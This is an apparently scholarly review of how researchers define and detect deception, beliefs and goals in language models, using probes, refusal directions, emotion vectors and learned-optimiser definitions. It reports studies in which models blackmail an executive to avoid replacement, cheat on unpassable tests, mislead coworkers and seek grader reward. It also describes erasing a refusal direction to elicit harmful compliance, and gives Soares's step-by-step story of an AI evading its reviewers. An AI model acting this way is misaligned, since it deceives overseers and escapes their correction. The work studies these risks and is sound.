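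Current methods produce only parts of a log. A sparse autoencoder can list active concepts, but a list of concepts isn't a proposition. Probes can decode some propositions, such as which squares on a game board hold black pieces, but only if researchers already know which propositions are true in the training examples. It is hard to see how to get similar labels for goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it may be incomplete or give false reasons.

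In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov questions whether even the decoded propositions are in the network. In one experiment that Chalmers cites, a model read that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos. Its activations for "Bob" and "Peru" shared a kind of tag, and a probe used the tags to recover who lived where. Tsvetkov compares this to putting the same label on two separate files. The probe combines the tagged items into a proposition, but the network may never do so. Tsvetkov also doubts that particular network states match particular attitudes.

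This matters less for safety than it might seem. If a model reliably acts on the fact that Bob lives in Peru, a developer can usually treat it as believing that he does, however the network stores the information. Tsvetkov considers a similar fallback and replies that describing the model in terms of tagged concepts might predict its behaviour equally well. That could be true for places of residence, but tagged concepts could replace beliefs and goals in safety work only if they included something that distinguishes wanting a war from expecting one.

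Tsvetkov also objects that a log of every attitude would never end, because anyone who believes that a certain chess move will win is also disposed to agree that the move will win or the moon is made of cheese, and to accept endless similar statements. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time. But that log would omit a harmful stereotype stored in the weights, which might influence a model's answers without ever becoming an active thought. Logging only attitudes with a measurable effect could miss those whose effects are too small to measure individually but add up.

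These problems are serious for a complete log but much less serious for a definition of one target. To find out whether a model has the goal of avoiding shutdown, researchers don't need to list everything it believes.

### Beliefs and desires without a mind

Many people deny that an AI system can believe anything, because they think belief requires a mind or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute with "generalised propositional attitudes", which include states that guide action as beliefs and desires do but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat could have them. Tsvetkov objects that nobody can evaluate such claims until someone specifies the conditions for having these states.

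Thormann does so for two of them, called g-beliefs and g-desires. This is a role definition, because it specifies what the states do and leaves open what they are made of. A system has a g-belief that p and a g-desire that q if it meets two conditions:

1. The two states together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
2. Each state can change while the other stays the same, and each such change functions to cause different behaviour.

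A thermostat that reads 18 degrees and has a target of 21 turns the heating on. It turns the heating off if the reading rises to 23 and the target stays the same, or if the reading stays at 18 and someone lowers the target to 15. The thermostat therefore meets both conditions, although it can have g-beliefs and g-desires only about temperature. A table fails the second condition because it can't do anything different. So does an animal's alarm call that always triggers flight, because the information that a predator is near and the instruction to flee can't vary separately.

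A state's "function" here is the reason it exists. Either a designer intended it to have certain effects, or training or evolution kept it because its effects were useful. G-beliefs can therefore be false, as a definition of deception requires. For example, a model trained to please its users might have the false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant, if having it was useful in training.

Thormann then rebuilds the traditional definition from these parts. Suppose the portfolio model tells its manager that the trade relied on public information. It strategically deceives the manager if:

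- its report causes the manager to believe this, and it is false;
- the model g-believes that it is false;
- the report results from a g-desire that the manager believe it, together with a g-belief that the report will have this effect.

If the manager sees through the report, only the first condition fails, and Thormann calls the result attempted strategic deception. Developers should treat an attempt as seriously as a success, because success may depend mostly on who reads the report.

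Researchers can also use the definition to decide what to look for. A deceiver must have states that track what other agents believe, and a thermostat has no such states. Researchers could check whether a model represents the effect of its own answer on the listener's beliefs, and whether interfering with that representation makes the model worse at deceiving. Thormann finds that the evidence doesn't yet show whether language models have states with this role.

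Experiments could resolve most of that uncertainty, but the notion of function is still partly indeterminate. A state that usually tracks truth may have survived training because it tracked what people find acceptable to say, and the two often coincide. Researchers who knew every weight could still disagree about which of the two the state has the function of tracking, and so about whether it is a g-belief that a statement is true.

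The definition also leaves out some dangerous systems. Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama model relied on a trained response to an opening phrase and needed no g-desire about what the testers believed. A similar model could completely mislead a safety team without meeting the definition of strategic deception.

### When a label stands in for evidence

Critics object that researchers often give a behaviour a psychological name and then treat the name as evidence of what is going on inside the system. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were excited when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unintentionally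 cueing Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar unsupported conclusions in AI research. In one study, models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary conversations at rates better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. But an image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. In other studies, a model was told both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes disobeyed the second instruction. A model told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another was better might be similarly inconsistent, and that would not be evidence of self-preservation.

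They don't claim that scheming is impossible or that the risk is small. For deception, they ask researchers to show that a model privately represents the facts accurately while giving false information. This is the belief condition again, which many experiments never test.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on deception, flattery, resistance to shutdown and other human-like failures. They divided the usual procedure into four stages (defining the behaviour, building the data, running the experiment and explaining the result) and identified nine recurring technical problems across them. One is that studies use the same word for different things. For example, one benchmark for "situational awareness" consists of tasks on a Linux computer, while another consists mostly of questions.

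They also ran their own experiments, some of them on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. When they scored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reported a similar rate after training on harmful data would therefore need to show that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

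Their test of deception probes is the most relevant to definitions. They gave two published probes examples in which the model said false or suspicious things without deceiving anyone, because it was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these examples as deception. The probes seem to have learned what deceptive text tends to look like rather than how to detect an intention to mislead.

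Gupta and colleagues propose separating three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, functional evidence shows that this reliably has a harmful effect, and causal evidence shows why the model does it. A claim about intent needs causal evidence, including experiments that intervene on the suspected cause and rule out others. They also recommend defining terms by observable criteria, and suggest that "deception" could mean systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. That would stop researchers from assuming an intention they haven't shown. But a model that was systematically wrong about emoji could then count as deceiving its evaluator, and Thormann rejected behavioural definitions for this reason.

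Taraz and colleagues reply that psychological terms are useful because they predict behaviour. They make no claim about humanlike mental states. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half much better than someone who doesn't. They offer this as a general observation about their runs and report no forecasting scores, but one of their experiments gives it some support.

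In that experiment, Alice's agent could accept a movable 4 p.m. appointment that clashed with Bob's only free time. Agents that knew Alice wanted to avoid Bob could present the appointment as fixed, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no such preference, agents usually asked to move the appointment. An observer who attributed the goal of avoiding Bob to the agent would have predicted this difference.

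Broader psychological labels predicted behavior less well. With no ready-made excuse available, 11 of 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statements. Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern: all its agents misled their colleagues in the main experiment but rarely used the excuse. The excuse experiment also had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the change. Still, labeling either model "deceptive" based on one experiment would have poorly predicted its behavior in the other. A goal tied to a situation can predict behavior even when a general character trait does not.

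Prediction also can't establish every part of strategic deception. Taraz and colleagues themselves define deception by behaviour and leave intent out of their labels. Models' written reasoning changes so much from moment to moment that it is often hard to tell whether an agent held a particular belief or acted on purpose.

### Finding a goal by changing beliefs

If behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals, researchers can learn about a model's goal by changing one of its beliefs and observing what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) applies this method to reward-seeking, in which a model aims for whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's answers during training. A reward-seeker should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change.

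Changing only a model's belief about what the grader prefers isn't enough to show that the model seeks reward. If researchers convince a model that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing certain loops in Python, and the model starts using them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore make the beliefs contrastive by teaching the model that the grader wants one thing and that its users or developers want another, so it can't satisfy both.

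They give the model these beliefs by training it further on artificial documents written as if the claims were true. They therefore don't need a prompt that describes the conflict and might reveal the test. They suggest that the method could also measure other tendencies that are hard to study in models that recognise evaluations.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and it had apparently made the model more inclined to please whoever it thought was scoring it.

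This comes close to turning Thormann's second condition into an experiment, because it changes a model's belief while the goal supposedly stays constant and measures how the model then behaves. It also answers much of the criticism about labels, because "reward-seeking" here refers to a particular pattern of response to an intervention, which a model could have failed to show.

The method can fail if the model doesn't fully accept the new belief, because a lack of change is then weak evidence about its goals. The model may also have a fixed habit of using list comprehensions. Teaching another copy of the model the reverse, that the grader rewards ordinary loops and the users want comprehensions, would help to rule this out, since a reward-seeker would switch to loops and a model with a fixed habit wouldn't. The test also compares only the goals that researchers thought to set against each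 other. A model with some third goal might write what the grader rewards for as long as doing so served that goal.

### The network and the character

Even when there is good evidence that an AI system has a goal, it may be unclear whose goal it is. Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and developers train them further to act as helpful assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in the first phase, and that the second phase brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

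If this is right, psychological terms suit the Assistant better than critics suggest, because the network learned its characters from text about people who have beliefs and goals. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms for this reason. Summerfield and colleagues start from a similar picture but draw a more sceptical conclusion, because watching an actor play a gangster tells us little about what the actor wants or how the actor will behave in other situations.

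The comparison with an actor is less reassuring for a system that is playing a character whenever anyone uses it. If the Assistant character lies to customers, they are misled whether or not anything behind the character intended to mislead them. The comparison does show that evidence about one character may not apply to another character brought out by a different prompt.

A definition of deception also has to attribute the belief and the intention to the same thing. A model playing a medieval peasant may say that the sun goes round the earth while its activations carry the information that this is false. If researchers read the belief from the network and the intention from the peasant's words, they will conclude that the model is lying. But the peasant believes what he says, and there may be nothing else that has intentions.

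Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the persona selection model explains the behaviour of AI assistants. On one view they describe, the network has no goals of its own and only simulates what the Assistant would probably do, so the beliefs and goals that matter would all be the Assistant's. But if the network also has goals of its own, a definition that refers only to the Assistant is incomplete.

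The same uncertainty affects attempts to make models safer. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the theory to three common training techniques and finds that the effect of each depends on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this either. The later versions of o3 might contain an Assistant that wants high scores, or a network that has learned to produce whichever character scores well. In the second case, an Assistant that sincerely denied wanting a high score could be telling the truth about itself.

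## Whether psychological states correspond to identifiable parts of a network

A definition of deception in terms of beliefs and goals describes the state researchers are looking for, but not which activations they should examine to find it. Many plans for detecting deception assume that this state corresponds to one recognisable part of the network, such as a feature or a circuit. There is good evidence that this is roughly true of simpler states, such as being about to refuse a request, but very little for deception.

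### Two kinds of description

Angelou and Smith (2025), whose argument Smith and colleagues cite, pointed out that nobody has explained how to get from the algorithmic descriptions that interpretability research produces to psychological ones such as "the model is deceiving its user". Even a complete list of a model's circuits wouldn't include a rule for which combinations of steps count as trying to deceive someone, and better tools for finding circuits wouldn't provide one. They concluded that anyone building a deception detector this way probably has to solve this problem first.

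The problem doesn't depend on whether models really have minds. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in saying that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict its behaviour. An explicit record of the belief inside the model might be enough for the model to have it, but isn't necessary. On this view, a belief is a pattern in behaviour across many situations, and the whole pattern need not come from one part of the network.

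### Four ways the two could be related

A psychological state would be easiest to define if it corresponded to a single part of the network. For example, if one direction were active when, and only when, a model had decided to refuse, researchers could replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement of that direction.

Deception might instead have no variable of its own but be made up of simpler states that do. A strategic deceiver plausibly needs models of the world, itself, and its users' beliefs, the ability to pursue a goal over time, and some way of hiding its reasoning. If researchers could read each of these separately, a detector could combine the readings, but it would have to combine them in the right way. An AI system that helps a novelist write about a con artist also represents what the victim believes and what the con artist wants, so a detector that only checked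 whether the parts were active might wrongly flag it.

A network might also represent the same thing several times, perhaps using different mechanisms for different phrasings of a question. Suppose a model has three mechanisms for detecting that its user is mistaken, and each handles a third of the cases. A perfect reading of one mechanism would miss the other two thirds. If the other two mechanisms can take over when researchers switch the first off, the model's behaviour won't change, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the first mechanism did nothing.

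The hardest possibility is that a psychological state emerges from the whole system and corresponds to no part of it. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, each cell on a grid turns on or off depending on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns called gliders move steadily across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, yet anyone watching can follow one and predict where it will go. A tendency to deceive could likewise be predictable without corresponding to any item in a description of the network's steps. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor who has seen all the parts of a university and then asks where the university is, not realising that it is the way those parts are organised. A search for "the deception circuit" could rest on the same mistake.

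Gliders are at least easy to describe. Some systems may have no description much shorter than the system itself, so the only way to find out what they will do would be to run them.

### A chess program that searches

Chess programs are a real example of knowledge that doesn't correspond to any part of the system. Suppose a program is choosing between moves A and B. The opponent has two possible replies to A, which lead to positions the program scores at 3 and 5. The two replies to B lead to positions scored at 9 and 1. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth 3, B is worth 1, and the program plays A. A real program makes a similar calculation over a vast tree of positions.

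Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero has a neural network that evaluates positions, and researchers can read some information about those positions from the network. But much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its tree search. If it chooses move A over move B because of what the search found 200 moves deep, neither resulting position need have a feature that marks A as better. Only the search as a whole represents that A is better. Smith, borrowing from Dennett, calls this tacit representation, as opposed to explicit representation by a particular part.

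Smith concedes that once the program has decided, some variable presumably records the decision, like the 3 and the 1 in the small example. The reasons for the decision may still not be recorded anywhere. Finding such a variable would be little help in detecting deception, because researchers can already see which answer a model gave, and whether the answer is deceptive depends on why the model gave it. If a model arrived at a misleading answer by searching through possible replies and their effects on the user, researchers would not learn about that search from a variable that records only the chosen answer.

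The same goes for habits. Smith and colleagues give the example of a discovered attack, where one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. A program may use discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them, even though its search found each one separately and the program has no feature for them. A more extreme case is a program that looks up stored answers in an enormous table. Some of the answers might count as deceptive, but a classifier that examined how the table was stored would find nothing they had in common.

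Nobody could build a convincing table of this kind, because it would need an astronomical amount of memory. Smith and colleagues also doubt that language models contain this exact kind of tree search. They use the chess program to show that such a system is possible, and suggest that models that reason in activations instead of words might resemble it more closely. Even in chess, a network may carry out part of a search where researchers can see it. In AXRP's *38.3* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Erik Jenner discusses a paper reporting evidence that a chess network had learned to look ahead. The paper concerns how such networks play well with only one pass through the network per move and no search tree.

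### The refusal direction

The best-known evidence for simple correspondence is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at several positions just after the request. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction for each layer and position, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

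To test whether a model needs this direction in order to refuse, they erased it, which means subtracting whatever part of the activations points along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here x is the activations, r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and r̂·x is the score along that direction. In the earlier example with three activations, erasing the direction (1, 0, 1) from (4, 6, 2) removes (3, 0, 3) and leaves (1, 6, −1). The score along (1, 0, 1) is then 1 − 1 = 0.

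Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. They refused far fewer when the direction was erased at every layer, and one wrote a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin addiction. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

The effect varied widely between models. Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights to remove the direction permanently, then tested them on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark. The edited Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of the requests, compared with 9.5% for the unedited model. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% without its default system prompt (its standing instructions), but only 4.4% with it. This suggests that Llama-2 70B had some other way of refusing, which the system prompt triggered.

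Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two findings from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for recognising that a request is harmful and a separate one for refusing, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper's explanation is that the categories share a core of features, while other features shape the style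 of the refusal.

Researchers can control refusal through a single direction, but that direction doesn't correspond one-to-one with a decision to refuse, because many other directions would work too. The original direction may also mix two states, because the prompts researchers used to find it differed in how harmful they were as well as in whether the models refused them.

Refusal is also a favourable case for finding a corresponding part of the network. Developers train it directly, and a model usually has to determine whether to refuse before it starts to answer. Strategic deception involves a relation between the model's beliefs, its goals and what someone else will think, and developers don't train it on purpose.

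### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found directions for states that nobody had set out to train. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, they changed when the researchers raised the dose in a message about taking Tylenol from a safe amount to a dangerous one.

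The researchers then added some of these vectors to the model's activations, or subtracted them, while it acted as an email assistant called Alex. In this test, Alex learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without these changes, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' typical size raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

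A similar pattern appeared on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one of the steered examples, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

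This is strong evidence that these vectors affect behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the vectors are the only cause. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer threaten to reveal it. The blackmail experiments used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.

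The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than a lasting state of the Assistant, which is what most people would mean by "the model is desperate". In one blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector rose sharply while the model was processing the executive's plea to keep the affair secret, and was high again when the Assistant planned its threat. The model could keep track of the Assistant's emotions by looking back over earlier text, but the researchers found no persistent activity that stored them. A detector based on this vector would need to tell whose desperation it was picking up. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* addresses part of this problem by using input texts without emotion words, so that differences in the activations come from expressing an emotion rather than reading about one.

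*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to Anthropic's term "functional emotions". Human emotions have variable neural signatures, which fits poorly with one consistent representation per emotion. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors change what Claude writes without doing this. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "emotion", but they don't weaken the blackmail results, which a developer could use whatever the vectors are called.

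### Why a deception detector is hard to check

It is hard to test whether deception has a readable counterpart in a network. The obvious test is to build a detector and try it on known cases, but as Smith and colleagues argue, hardly any cases are known with enough confidence. Their examples show that seemingly obvious labels can be doubtful.

Some apparent deception may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that learned to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants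 more critically, which the monitor failed to detect. It may have planned this or only learned a habit.

Other cases may be role-play. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma, a small model, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

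A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same request almost always made it drop the characters from MASK, and it also worked when they had asked Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. Gemini may therefore have believed it was Qwen, and if so, labelling its answers as lies would train a detector on honest mistakes.

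These doubts are hard to resolve because beliefs, desires and actions have to be worked out together. If we know two, we can often infer the third. For example, we know roughly what animals want, so we can infer what they believe from what they do. With language models, we are uncertain about both beliefs and desires. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so there may be no other behavior to check them against.

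Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and think that each helps but isn't enough:

| Workaround | Why it helps | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes are false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Silent deception gets the label "honest" |
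| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they tried to add | They have to check that it took hold, and a model trained to hide it is harder to check |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict what the model says | There are more rival explanations for each action |
| Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without some complex cases |

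Detecting known falsehoods seems the most promising of these, but Smith and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it would catch all strategic deception. Many of the agents in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company misled their coworkers using only true statements, and even a perfect falsehood detector would have missed them.

Games might remove the need to label each statement. If two equally good players compete at a game that rewards bluffing, each should win about half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more, the detector is probably giving useful information. But the detector may have learned something specific to the game. In Werewolf, where some players have a secret role and benefit from lying about it, a detector could do well just by recognising who has that role. Smith and colleagues suggest testing detectors on variations of a game for this reason.

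Other researchers agree that labels are a central problem. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers in San Francisco. They almost unanimously agreed that researchers who work on deception detection must explain how they establish whether a model is really lying, and strongly supported requiring them to specify exactly what their method is meant to detect. Their favourite test was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another team, which can question the model, tries to catch it. This gives clearer labels than most tests because the first team knows what the task was, but it doesn't show whether the model pursues the task strategically or by reflex.

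### What the replies answer

One reply to Angelou and Smith is that progress on particular states doesn't need a general theory. Arditi and colleagues found a way to control refusal without explaining how psychological states in general relate to computation. This is a good answer to the claim that the general problem has to be solved first, but it doesn't show that deception will also correspond to something simple in the network. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* warns against treating the examples that fit a theory as typical of everything a network does, and researchers have started with the examples that were easiest to find. Even if deception does have a readable counterpart, researchers would need to find it before models could deceive them successfully.

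Researchers can accept that psychological states are emergent and still look inside the network. Whatever a model does, some computation produces it, even if that computation is the entire network. Finding that only half the network matters for some kind of deception would be progress, though far short of a working detector. Calling the whole search a "category mistake" therefore seems too strong.

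A supervised probe avoids much more of the problem because it doesn't need a theory linking psychological and algorithmic descriptions. The pattern it learns from labelled examples could combine several simpler states, and nobody would have to know which ones. But the labels must be correct, so the probe depends entirely on the step that Smith and colleagues find hardest. The deceptive cases must also have something in common that honest ones lack, or the probe won't work on new cases. A chess program's discovered attacks might have no such common feature.

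Results from 2026 show how much a probe's score depends on the examples used. Researchers often score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions had scored 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In another study, the average score across four models fell to 0.376 outside the original setting after further reinforcement learning, although that training had not targeted the probe.

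*The Truth Was Never Gone* traces such failures partly to the contexts the probes were trained on. Truth probes trained only on models following instructions honestly scored near zero on deceptive answers, meaning they ranked those answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the activations still carried the information. A likely explanation is that when a model always answers truthfully, the true answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe can learn to track the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth.

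The mixed training worked because the researchers knew which answers were true and which the model had been led to falsify. For simple facts, such knowledge may also be enough to answer the labelling problem. Researchers can ask a model about the capital of France in many ways and contexts, and if its answers agree, there is little doubt about what it believes. It is much harder to establish what a model believes about the statements a developer would most want to check, such as that a safeguard is adequate or that a program has no security flaws.

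In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) question whether developers should aim for a single deception detector. A universal probe improved the score by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, but experiments on artificial data suggested that developers could do about as well if they knew the type in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception threaten them and train a probe for each. A company might, for example, train one probe for false reports to managers and another for deliberate failure on tests, but it would have no probe for a kind of deception it hadn't thought of.

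## Definitions in terms of features, directions and circuits

Researchers can also define a safety property as the presence or absence of a particular structure in a network. For example, a model might count as having a hidden goal if it contains a certain kind of circuit, or as deceiving someone if a certain feature is active. In principle, anyone with the weights could then check whether a present model has the property. But these definitions can only refer to structures that somebody has already described, and the descriptions keep changing.

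### The learned optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential definition of this kind. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective.

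Whether something is an optimiser depends on its algorithm, not its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes, and every door is red. The agent might learn the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and it would earn full reward in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

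The definition leaves out an agent that makes the same mistake without searching. If training had produced only a reflex to turn towards anything red, the agent would end up at many of the same objects, but it would not be an optimiser. Santos-Grueiro's altered Llama model would not be one either. Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because they expected it to make a system pursue one objective coherently in new situations, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

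The definition is also vague about borderline cases. The paper says that networks that classify images are not, in general, optimisers. But a typical classifier calculates a score for every possible label and picks the highest, which looks like a very short search. To exclude it, the definition would have to specify how much searching is enough and what makes an objective explicit.

The definition remains useful for explaining how a capable model could end up with the wrong goal, but recent experiments on goals don't require it. Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3 by changing its beliefs, without having to find a search or a stored objective. Evidence that a chess network learned to look ahead suggests that training can produce something like a search. But the objective in chess is already known, while researchers studying a language model would have to find one that nobody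 had specified.

### From neurons to features and beyond

Definitions by structure also depend on the units that researchers use to describe a network. Before turning to features, researchers hoped to use single neurons or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). In 2023, researchers at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find a network's "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out and has no units that can be split into smaller ones. The paper's experiments suggest that autoencoders don't find such a set.

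Features describe activations in isolation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents circuits as a way to show how features interact across layers, but notes that other descriptions are possible. In the 1990s, for example, some researchers studied a network that read its input one symbol at a time and described it as a machine that moves between a limited number of states.

Researchers have since proposed more units. Transcoders approximate what part of a network computes instead of reconstructing its activations, and crosscoders are used to find features that span several layers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites both and offers a framework based on "atomic interpretable units". Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the autoencoders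 had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

A definition of deception written in terms of neurons in 2020 would have needed rewriting in terms of features by 2023, and perhaps rewriting again since. If the chosen neuron responded to deception, French and cooking recipes, no single feature would replace it, and somebody would have to decide which of the old definition's classifications to keep.

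A feature's role can change even if the method stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training.

### Deception without a deceptive step

A better set of units would not help if the harm came from the way harmless steps combine. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving people would help an AI system reach its objectives, that remains a fact about the world even after the system is trained to avoid deceptive thoughts, and a system that is good at finding and using facts may find and use this one.

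Soares tells a story about an AI system that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so internal mechanisms cut off any thought that resembles deception, including thoughts about people reviewing its work. The system notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. The delays occur because people are reading the instructions, but the system can't think about that. It estimates that there is more than a 1% chance of a very long message locking up the laboratory for 200 years, and it tries to prevent this:

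1. One process looks for the cause of the delays, but the internal mechanisms keep cutting it off.
2. A second process notices the interruptions and treats them as an ordinary fault.
3. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format that the system also uses for strategy games and network routing. The operators become points in the graph, and their tendency to check the work carefully becomes a set of numbers.
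4. A search through the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one.

The system has found a way to evade its reviewers without triggering the mechanisms against deception, which have never had to work on graphs. The developers could extend these mechanisms to graphs, but doing so might damage the system's ability to play games and route traffic.

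Defining "deceptive" as having an active deception feature is incomplete, because no such feature is active at any step in this story. Adding more features may not help, because those features could also be active when the system plans a harmless delivery route.

The story is also a hard case for psychological definitions. The system tells no lies, and its plan may not depend on what the operators believe, so its behavior might not count as strategic deception under Thormann's definition. A developer worried about such cases should probably make evading review a separate target. Soares also regards deception mainly as an example of a broader problem.

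Soares calls the story unlikely and too specific, and offers no experiment to support it. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, objected that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deception. He also objected that the system in the story seems to misunderstand the consequences of its own actions, a problem researchers already knew about, and that it is unclear why a blocked system would turn to graphs rather than something more mundane.

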